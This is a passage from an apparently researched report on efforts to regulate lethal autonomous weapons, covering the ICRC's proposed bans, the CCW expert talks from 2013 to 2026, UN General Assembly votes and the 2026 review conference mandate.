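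Defenders of the argument can reply that the law of war already rules out some methods regardless of the number of deaths. An army may not use poison even if it expects to win sooner and lose fewer people. States also banned blinding lasers, although many people would rather be blind than dead. But governments agreed about those methods, and they disagree about autonomous weapons. Sparrow, whose earlier article did much to start the debate, argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for letting machines choose targets in at least some settings.

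The appeal to dignity is the only one of these arguments that better technology could not weaken, so a permanent ban on machines that kill people probably has to rely on it. But nobody can settle it with evidence, so a government that does not already share the moral view has little reason to change its mind.

### How predictable does a weapon have to be?

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is most concerned about machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples, and especially about weapons that keep learning after launch. It also worries about swarms. Drones that each follow simple rules may together do something nobody intended, so a commander could know only the probabilities of different outcomes.

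ICRC (2019) noted that civilian safety standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars require human supervision, reliable behaviour and a way to switch the machine off safely. An autonomous weapon has to work in much less orderly conditions, where an enemy is trying to jam, hack or fool it.

The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons is hard to apply because every weapon is unpredictable to some extent. When the ICRC announced the proposal, Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that he expected the debate to turn to what counts as an unpredictable autonomous weapon. For example, software might identify tanks correctly in 99 per cent of 100,000 tests, which would make its average performance predictable, even though nobody could predict its reasoning or explain how it reached any particular answer. A military engineer may reasonably say that commanders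 need reliable results, and that few pilots could explain how their own radar works.

The best reply is that test results hold only in conditions that resemble the tests. If an enemy paints its tanks differently or parks decoys among civilian lorries, the 99 per cent figure may no longer apply, and a user who does not know what the software responds to cannot tell when that has happened. This justifies tougher requirements for weapons that nobody can explain, but it does not show where the limit should be. The ICRC asks only that users can predict the effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which each government could interpret to suit its own weapons unless states agreed on a testing standard.

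### The problem of timing

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. Early on, a government can control a technology easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and officials depend on the technology, which makes it hard to control. Heyns applied this dilemma to autonomous weapons and thought that 2013 might be the best chance to act.

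Supporters of an early ban are more worried about acting too late. Human Rights Watch (2013) wanted one before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine" made the weapons impossible to stop. Heyns added that promises of restraint tend not to last. Armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and ruled out attacks, but changed their minds once attacks offered an advantage. He also warned that forecasts of a large role for these weapons could attract money and so help make themselves come true.

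Opponents are more worried about acting too early. Negotiators might ban something that would have saved civilians, or define the weapon so badly that the ban missed the dangerous versions. The ICRC replies that it judges undeployed weapons by their foreseeable effects. That is reasonable when a weapon's effects follow from its purpose, as with blinding lasers. Predicting how often an autonomous weapon will hit the wrong person is much harder, because that depends on software that engineers are still improving.

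Whether it is worse to ban too much or too little depends partly on how easily states could correct the mistake. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that banned too much would be difficult to relax, since any party could block a change. If states banned too little, they would later have to take the weapon away from armies that relied on it. A moratorium is a compromise because governments can let it lapse when they know more, as several major powers did with the five-year ban on bombing from balloons. States could also reduce the risk of a mistake by banning a purpose, such as hunting people, as they did with lasers designed to blind.

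Autonomous weapons are already in use, so a ban on the whole category would no longer be preemptive, and opponents of a ban can no longer argue that there is nothing to judge. Governments have years of experience with weapons that fire at missiles, radars and warships, and can use it to write rules for those weapons. The ICRC says that armies still use autonomous weapons mainly against objects, so an early ban on weapons that target people could still be preemptive. Each credible report of such a weapon in combat makes that harder to argue.

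### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. It was still calling for both bans in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Under its proposal, states would regulate other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the number of strikes. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

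In 2021 the ICRC suggested limits on autonomous weapons "such as" allowing only targets that are military by nature and keeping the weapons away from civilians. By 2026 it presented both limits as requirements. The table applies the 2026 version to three weapons.

| | Anti-missile gun on a warship | Loitering munition that hunts radars | Drone that selects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Missiles, which are military by nature | Military radars, which are military by nature | People |
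| Predictability | Good on the open sea | Depends on nearby signals and decoys | Poor, because a person's status can change in seconds |
| Time and area | Short range, brief engagements | Possibly hours over a wide area | Limits would not make it lawful |
| Civilians nearby | Usually none | Possible | Limits would not make it lawful |
| Supervision | A sailor can stop it | Possible while the radio link works | Supervision would not make it lawful |
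| Result | Allowed | Allowed within tight limits | Banned |

The warship's gun is an easy case, but the same gun is harder to judge on land, where an army might use it to shoot down rockets aimed at a town, with civilians all around it. Read literally, the ICRC's rule would forbid this use, even though the gun would be protecting those civilians. States would almost certainly insist on an exception for defence against incoming missiles and rockets, and they would have a good argument for it.

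A radar-seeking loitering munition circles over an area until it detects radar signals, then dives at their source. The main danger is that it may attack a lawful type of target in the wrong place, such as a radar on the roof of a block of flats. Limits on time and area reduce this danger considerably. A munition that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours covers 2,400 square-kilometre-hours. One that searches 25 square kilometres for 20 minutes covers about eight, so its commander has far less to foresee.

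The law already gives the commander some flexibility. If several munitions attack radars in one operation against an enemy's air defences, the ICRC accepts that he may count each strike's contribution to the whole operation when he weighs its military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. He may not do this for unrelated strikes by the same weapon. If the enemy jams the radio link and nobody can call the munition back, it must destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose.

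The ICRC would ban the drone even if it were accurate and no civilians were near. Everyone in a stretch of trench may be an enemy soldier, but some may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a swarm that could not recognise this might kill them all. The law of war forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

An autonomous munition that destroys a tank also kills the crew, but the ICRC would allow it as long as the tank was the target. If being killed by a machine violates a soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why sitting in a tank should make a difference. The ICRC can defend its distinction between people and objects on legal grounds, since a tank is a military objective by nature and is far easier to recognise than a person's intention to surrender. States drew the same line for landmines in 1997, when they banned mines set off by a person but left anti-vehicle mines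 legal.

The ban on targeting people would still let an operator select a soldier on a screen and send a drone after him. Armies would give up only the drone's ability to find people by itself, but they would want that ability most when jamming had cut the operator's link to the drone.

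## What did the talks on autonomous weapons achieve from 2013 to 2025?

By the end of 2025, after twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons, states had produced eleven non-binding principles, an unfinished draft and three General Assembly resolutions, but had not begun to negotiate a treaty. Most governments that took a position wanted new rules of some kind, but a few military powers kept the word "negotiate" out of every CCW mandate.

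### From a campaign to a group of experts

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, to press for a preemptive ban. France proposed adding the subject to the CCW's programme for 2014, and Human Rights Watch urged other states to support it, according to JURIST's *UN concludes first multilateral meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014). The parties agreed to the proposal in November 2013.

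Governments committed themselves to little in 2014. The mandate, which the UN disarmament office quotes on its page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, provided for a four-day informal meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The chair would write a report "under his own responsibility", so no government had to accept what it said, and a state that opposed new rules lost nothing by attending. Later mandates kept the awkward phrase about emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons, probably because it let governments discuss these weapons without agreeing on a definition.

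The meeting took place in May 2014. Its main common ground was "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must keep some real judgement over a weapon's use of force. According to Reaching Critical Will, many delegations thought the concept could be useful, while others wanted to study it further. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported that 90 countries, including 76 parties to the CCW, attended the next meeting in April 2015.

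The third informal meeting, in April 2016, had slightly more power because its participants could agree on recommendations by consensus. That December the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017.

The chairs of the informal meetings could describe what most delegations thought, but the conference only took note of their reports. The new group adopted its reports by consensus, which gave its conclusions more weight but let any party keep a majority view out of them.

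### The eleven guiding principles

The experts drafted ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018 and added an eleventh in August 2019. The session where they agreed on it ran until 3:08 a.m., according to Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, an account from Reaching Critical Will. The vast majority of governments supported some version of human control, but the United States, France, Russia and Britain refused to include the term "human control" in the new principle. France's position was odd because its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that escaped human control.

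Acheson campaigns for a ban, but the resulting text fits Acheson's account because it refers to "human-machine interaction" instead of human control. CCW parties endorsed all eleven principles in November 2019, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) on that meeting lists them in an annex.

The principles confirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A government that endorses them therefore cannot consistently blame a massacre on a machine rather than a person. The principles also require states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, and direct developers to consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.

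But the principle on human-machine interaction leaves the central dispute open. Under it, this interaction "may take various forms" and can happen at different points in a weapon's life, as long as it ensures that the weapon's use complies with the law. Suppose engineers test a munition for two years, an officer programs it to look for radars, and it then searches for six hours without a radio link. One government could say that people interacted with the weapon when they tested and programmed it. Another could object that nobody controlled it when it chose its target. Both could endorse the principle, because it sets no minimum level of interaction.

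The principle on responsibility has a similar gap, because it requires humans to remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons but does not specify which humans. It therefore does not resolve Sparrow's problem of choosing between the programmer and the commander. The principles also do not define an autonomous weapon or identify any that would be unlawful. The experts affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

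Several principles also protect the interests of governments that were wary of a treaty. One is that states should consider how the technology might help armies obey the law, a point the United States had stressed. Another is that policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The last calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which suited governments that preferred a forum where they had a veto. France and Germany later presented the eleven principles as a "political declaration", and Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament group, criticised the change of label. By then 29 states supported a ban, according to Acheson.

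### The failure of 2021

The parties also gave the experts two more years. In August 2019 delegates could not agree on whether the group should "consider" or "develop" parts of a framework for autonomous weapons. In November they included both tasks and added "clarification".

In 2021 the group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen, drafted a report that divided autonomous weapons into those that were unacceptable and those that states should regulate to ensure human control. It also proposed a new group in 2022 with a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". On the last day of talks a few governments, including the United States, Britain, India and Russia, had these parts removed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). The group made no recommendation on what should happen next and left the decision to the Sixth Review Conference,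 which met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked the conference for "an ambitious plan". The United States proposed that the parties spend two years considering a voluntary code of conduct, but Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the idea won little support. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applied to autonomous weapons, but other delegations thought the problem was too urgent for just taking stock. The conference agreed to ten days of talks in 2022, where experts would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland's ambassador, Felix Baumann, warned that technology might overtake the talks, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

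Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The Fortune article *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) also listed Britain among the opponents.

Campaigners said that these governments had overruled a majority, but its size depends on how one counts. Human Rights Watch named 40 countries that had called for new law, while Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* (2021) put the number at 68. The CCW had 125 parties at the time, so even the higher figure was only just over half. The list of 40 also included Egypt, which had signed the convention but never ratified it. Human Rights Watch added that dozens more countries had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Including them makes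 the majority comfortable, but governments that endorsed the goal only through a bloc may care less about the outcome than those that called for new law themselves.

Supporters of a treaty could have negotiated outside the CCW, as they had done over landmines in 1997. At the end of the conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said jointly that they were willing to consider this, according to Klare (2022), *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, in the magazine Arms Control Today. Stop Killer Robots thought talks elsewhere had become likely. But by the end of 2025, no group of states had opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW.

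### A three-year mandate and a rolling text

When the experts met in 2022, governments were as divided as before. Eleven countries, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a complete draft protocol. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed principles and good practices instead. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists options ranging from a binding instrument to "no further legal measures". The experts did agree that a state bears international responsibility for any unlawful act involving these weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey the law of war. This was slightly more specific than the 2019 principle on responsibility, but it added nothing to existing law.

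In November 2023 CCW parties finally agreed to give the experts a more demanding task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group received its first three-year mandate, with ten days of meetings each year. It would report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, but the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

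Under the old mandate, the experts only had to consider proposals. The new one required them to produce a text but still did not allow them to negotiate a treaty.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, responded with what he called a "rolling text", which he revised after each session. He explained it to diplomats in New York in May 2025, in a briefing published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The text was his own "best guess" at the elements of a future instrument, so no government had endorsed it. It had five parts, or "boxes":

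- a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon
- the application of the law of war
- prohibitions and regulations
- further measures, such as reviews of weapons and steps to prevent bias
- responsibility and accountability

Many of the regulations resembled the limits the ICRC had proposed. Under the draft, a weapon also could not change its own mission parameters without human judgement and control.

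Delegations were still arguing about whether the description should include defensive systems already in service. They also disagreed about how much human involvement the law required and when. In den Bosch asked whether an operator who took a device out of its box had intervened in what it did. "Probably not", he said, but he could not say exactly where the line was. His latest draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase he expected to provoke more discussion.

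That phrase is probably the best evidence that the talks had made progress. In 2019 four military powers refused to accept any reference to human control in a list of non-binding principles. Six years later the words were in a draft that all four were discussing. In den Bosch believed that everybody now accepted the need for some human involvement, since no army wants a weapon it cannot predict. The word "context-appropriate" made this easier to accept, because a government could argue that in some contexts very little control was appropriate.

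In den Bosch also defended the slow pace, because he thought it better to take extra time and keep everyone on board than to produce a quick text with little support from the main military powers. This is a reasonable case for the consensus rule, but armies go on developing the weapons during the talks. He acknowledged that the group had started by discussing "a concern of the future" and was now discussing "a topic of today".

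In September 2025, 42 states, about a third of the CCW's membership, said in a joint statement that the group should begin negotiating an instrument based on the rolling text, and that they were ready to do so. That many states could have started negotiations outside the convention, but inside it a single party could block them.

The experts did not finish by the end of 2025. That September, three regional groups told the CCW's staff that they could not find anyone to chair its annual meeting in November. A Ugandan diplomat took the job on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three and deal only with administration, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The meeting held no general debate and confirmed ten more days of expert talks for 2026.

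### The turn to the General Assembly

Meanwhile, Austria had led an effort to bring the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and countries outside the CCW can take part. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, expressing concern about the weapons and asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

Guterres published his report on 6 August 2024, based on the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. He found "widespread recognition" that human control was essential and called for a legally binding instrument by 2026, when the experts' mandate would end.

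Under Guterres's two-tier proposal, states would regulate some autonomous weapons and prohibit those that function without human control or oversight "and that cannot be used in compliance with" the law of war. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be prohibited, the ban covers only weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which existing law already forbids. If either condition is enough, the ban also covers weapons that could be used lawfully but function without human control or oversight. Guterres presumably meant the broader version, since in the same report he called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line.

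According to an analysis by Stop Killer Robots that Klare and Liang cite, 47 states supported some form of prohibition or regulation in their submissions. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States were among those that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

The Assembly's second resolution, 79/62, went further than the first by arranging consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The third, 80/57, was more cautious, calling on CCW parties to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations" but not arranging more consultations. Stop Killer Robots believed that most countries wanted to start negotiations urgently, and its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect this.

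States vote on each resolution twice, in the First Committee and then in a plenary meeting of the whole Assembly.

| Resolution | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 78/241 | Plenary, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 79/62 | Plenary, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
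| 80/57 | First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 80/57 | Plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Small changes in these totals mean little because attendance varies. In late 2023, for example, the total fell from 164 votes to 152 mostly because of absences, as 26 states did not vote in the plenary.

Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all voted for the 2023 resolution but abstained in 2024. Of the six, only Poland still abstained in the 2025 plenary. These governments may have disliked the New York consultations, which the 2024 resolution created and the 2025 resolution did not renew. The war in Ukraine may also have made them reluctant to limit a useful weapon, but that would not by itself explain why five of them stopped abstaining while the war continued.

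The votes show that nearly all governments were willing to call autonomous weapons a serious concern, but not that 164 governments wanted a treaty. None of the three resolutions required anyone to negotiate, and the United States voted for two of them while opposing a binding instrument. The 42 states that offered to negotiate in September 2025 are a better measure of firm commitment, although other governments may have supported negotiations without joining that statement.

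### How the main military powers changed

The table compares six governments' plenary votes, using the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the 2024 record of the same name and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2025 account names only the states that voted against or abstained, so a government missing from it either voted in favour or did not vote.

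| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against |
| Britain | For | For | For or not voting |
| India | Against | Abstained | For or not voting |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |

**The United States** consistently preferred voluntary standards to a treaty, but its votes changed. In 2012 it became the first country to publish a policy on autonomous weapons, and in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct. It supported the Assembly's resolutions under President Joe Biden, but under President Donald Trump it voted against even the mild text of 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it also reversed its vote on a related resolution about military AI, saying the resolution risked leading to "centralized control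 over a critical technology". The same reasoning probably explains its vote on autonomous weapons. By 2025 the United States was objecting to international discussion that it had recently supported, as well as to a treaty.

**Russia** hardly changed its position. It resisted human control in 2019, helped to block negotiations in 2021 and voted against all three resolutions. Acheson reports that in 2019 Russia denied that autonomy was a central characteristic of autonomous weapons.

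**Israel** helped to block negotiations in 2021, abstained on the first two resolutions and joined the United States in voting against the third.

**India** opposed the 2023 resolution, abstained in 2024 and did not oppose the 2025 text. This does not necessarily mean it had become more open to a treaty, which it had resisted in 2021, because the 2025 resolution left the work to the CCW, where India kept its veto.

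**Britain** sided with the United States in rejecting the term "human control" in 2019 and in removing the negotiating mandate from the experts' report in 2021. It then voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and did not follow the United States into opposition in 2025. It supported discussion more steadily than the United States did, but had not endorsed a treaty.

**China** is the hardest to classify. Human Rights Watch included it among the 40 countries that wanted new law in 2021, with the note "on use only". Campaigners could therefore say that a leading military power supported a ban, but China was asking to ban only the use of the weapons, which would let every army continue to develop and stockpile them.

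China's definition was also extremely narrow. In a paper for the experts' 2018 session, it said the weapons should be defined by at least five characteristics: they would be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances and targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. China used much the same list in 2022 to separate unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

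If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned, an off switch would exempt it. A drone that hunted soldiers by itself would also fall outside the ban if it could tell them from civilians. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be illegal, and few commanders would want one they could not stop. China could therefore support this ban without giving up any weapon it was likely to build.

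China's position can be read more generously. The protocol on blinding lasers also bans use but not development, and it too began with a narrow class of weapon. China gave negotiators an opening by accepting that states should prohibit some autonomous weapons outright, which Russia did not accept. But China abstained on all three of the Assembly's resolutions.

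## What did states agree, and what did they refuse, in 2026?

In 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons and on rules drawn largely from existing law, but they refused to commit to negotiating a treaty. The Group of Governmental Experts finished its report in September, and the General Assembly's First Committee passed another resolution in October. In November the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the experts two more years to write "an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

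### The experts' report

Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, circulated a draft report on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted the final version on the evening of 4 September. The UN has published unofficial transcripts of the last sessions, generated by speech-recognition software.

The report keeps the core of the December draft's definition, which depends on whether a weapon can identify, select and engage a target by itself. Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that the group understood the definition to cover what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to the UN transcript of 4 September. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function and did not adopt them, so a government cannot exclude a weapon by calling it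 defensive. On this reading, a ship's gun with an automatic mode remains an autonomous weapon even while a sailor aims it by hand.

A new phrase, "specific group of targets", seems to narrow the definition. In den Bosch explained that it means a group that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition therefore appears to exclude a homing missile that a crew fires at one column of tanks, but it covers a missile sent to find any tank of a given model. The Pentagon's rule for "fire and forget" munitions is similar, so American forces could probably accept the definition without reclassifying much of their arsenal.

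The word "lethal" also stayed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few governments that insisted on it in 2025, because it appears in the group's title and mandate. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged governments not to weaken the definition, since every later provision depends on it. Burkhalter reported in a letter to Swissinfo readers, *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, that all 128 parties had now agreed on a definition and certain basic principles. That is true, but the group calls it a working definition, and governments can still change it.

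The prohibitions add little to existing law. The December draft would ban autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. It would also ban aiming any autonomous weapon at civilians. The draft did not include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although under one clause states should restrict the weapons to "military objects". On 3 September, Switzerland's delegate said the revised draft still followed the two-tier approach.

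### What changed after December

The most important known cut is the paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed it, explaining in a session recorded in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to cover transfers. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to transfer the weapons, so on this point the experts' draft was now narrower than its best-known precedent.

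The wording on human control also changed. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch used the same order when he presented the finished report. In that order, "human" may describe only the judgement. A government could then argue that an officer exercises judgement by choosing a type of target, and that software may control the rest of the attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended linking "human" to both words. The order may matter, since four military powers refused to accept the term "human control" at all in 2019.

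| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain from" it | Deleted from the revised draft |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Commanders and operators understand its limits and effects | Its use and effects "can be understood" |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", each under its own obligations |
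| Accountability | States must have mechanisms to investigate incidents | Shorter text that avoids interfering in internal matters |

Delegations also removed the December draft's references to ethics and to the design of weapons. That draft did not mention predictability or explainability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes a January meeting at which participants noted that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing. In den Bosch said on 3 September that one paragraph still contained terms that some delegations did not recognise as part of the law of war. He kept them at that stage because they mattered greatly to many others, and added an explanation of what they required. He also replaced the duty to ensure that people understood a weapon with a requirement only that the weapon can be understood, because he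 thought understanding was difficult to ensure. An army could then field a munition whose manual explained its limits, even if the soldiers who launched it had not learned them.

Legal reviews are an exception to this weakening, since the text now says states "must" conduct them. But Turkey said for the record that every "must" reflects existing duties and applies to each state only as far as those duties go. Turkey, like the United States, has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires reviews of new weapons. Its delegate added that accepting the text did not mean accepting its rules as customary law. These statements make it harder for campaigners to argue later that the report shows what all states believe the law requires.

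Switzerland called the draft from the morning of 3 September a minimum and warned against further deletions. That draft had at least 47 paragraphs before its recommendations. By the next evening, Turkey's delegate was citing the recommendations as paragraph 46, so delegations had probably cut or merged at least two paragraphs. Austria later complained at the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still called the agreed elements "no minor feat".

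The agreement was easier to reach because the text was not binding. France reminded the other states that they were not writing a treaty, and Portugal argued that this gave them more flexibility. These were sensible reasons to accept an imperfect draft, but they also make the consensus weak evidence that the same governments would accept the same wording in a binding protocol.

### Five days in Geneva

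In October 2026 the First Committee adopted its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. The experts had recommended that the conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue, but they had not recommended negotiations.

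To fill that gap, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict the weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Campaigners wanted a faster timetable. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that unless states banned weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

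*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. It was written for a newsletter of Lex International, which supports a treaty. On the Monday, Russia objected to the participation of observers and blocked the agenda. Observers include campaigners, international organisations and states outside the CCW. Once the talks resumed, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states also supported a one-year deadline.

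By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Another sentence now said that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary".

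On Friday afternoon a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Løvold writes that nobody really seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. During the night the supporters of a treaty made one concession after another:

- The "framework protocol" became an ordinary "protocol".
- The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
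- The presumption then disappeared, leaving an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".
- At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States, saying it weakened the text alongside Russia during the week, but his account of the last hours attributes the final objections only to Russia. Other governments may have shared those objections. The meetings were closed, and under the consensus rule a government can stay silent once another has raised the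 same objection. According to Khaama Press, the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed the proposed approach.

### How many states wanted a treaty?

In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC describes the October resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. These figures measure different levels of commitment, and many states appear in more than one row of the table.

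| What the states did | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the October resolution | 163 | First Committee |
| Supported binding rules within a fairly short time | About 100 | Khaama Press |
| Said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text | More than 70 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Supported a one-year deadline | About 12 | Løvold |
| Submitted the proposal for treaty negotiations | 7 | Khaama Press |

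Like the votes on the earlier resolutions, the vote of 163 is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. The figure of about 100 measures that support more directly, but it is a reporter's estimate and may include governments outside the CCW, which could speak in Geneva but not block or approve a decision.

The 70 states are the firmest large group because each said publicly that it was ready to negotiate and named a text to start from. The count comes from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, but readers can check it against those statements. Sixty-six of the 70 belong to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. A year earlier, 42 states had made a similar offer. Support for negotiations therefore grew while the text became weaker, perhaps because a modest text is easier to endorse as a starting point.

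### What the new mandate allows

The review conference decided that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have two years to do so and may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". She admitted that António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the way to one was "still open". According to Khaama Press, she accepted that people could see the result as a success or a disappointment. She expressed disappointment that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention, at a time when conflict and civilian deaths were growing.

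The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, was more positive. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that he told journalists the coming work would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could regulate. That is a reasonable hope, since the experts' elements already make this distinction. But delegates had removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate a few hours earlier, so a government that dislikes his plan can say it never agreed to it.

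The ICRC regretted that states had not given themselves "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and said they had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate that states did agree "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement". Human Rights Watch complained that the mandate did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

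The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 states adopted a binding treaty. Opponents have much more to argue about in the CCW's mandate, however, because it mentions neither a protocol nor any prohibition, whereas the cybercrime mandate specified a convention.

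Still, the parties are asking the experts for more than they did in earlier mandates. In 2021 they told the experts to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument", and now they want the instrument itself. Tegmark's word "empty" is therefore too strong, though progress is slow and any party can stop it. The experts need consensus on the text and on their advice about its legal status, and the parties then need consensus to adopt it as a protocol.

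Even if all this goes well, binding rules are years away. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031, and only for the states that had joined it.

### Treaties outside the CCW

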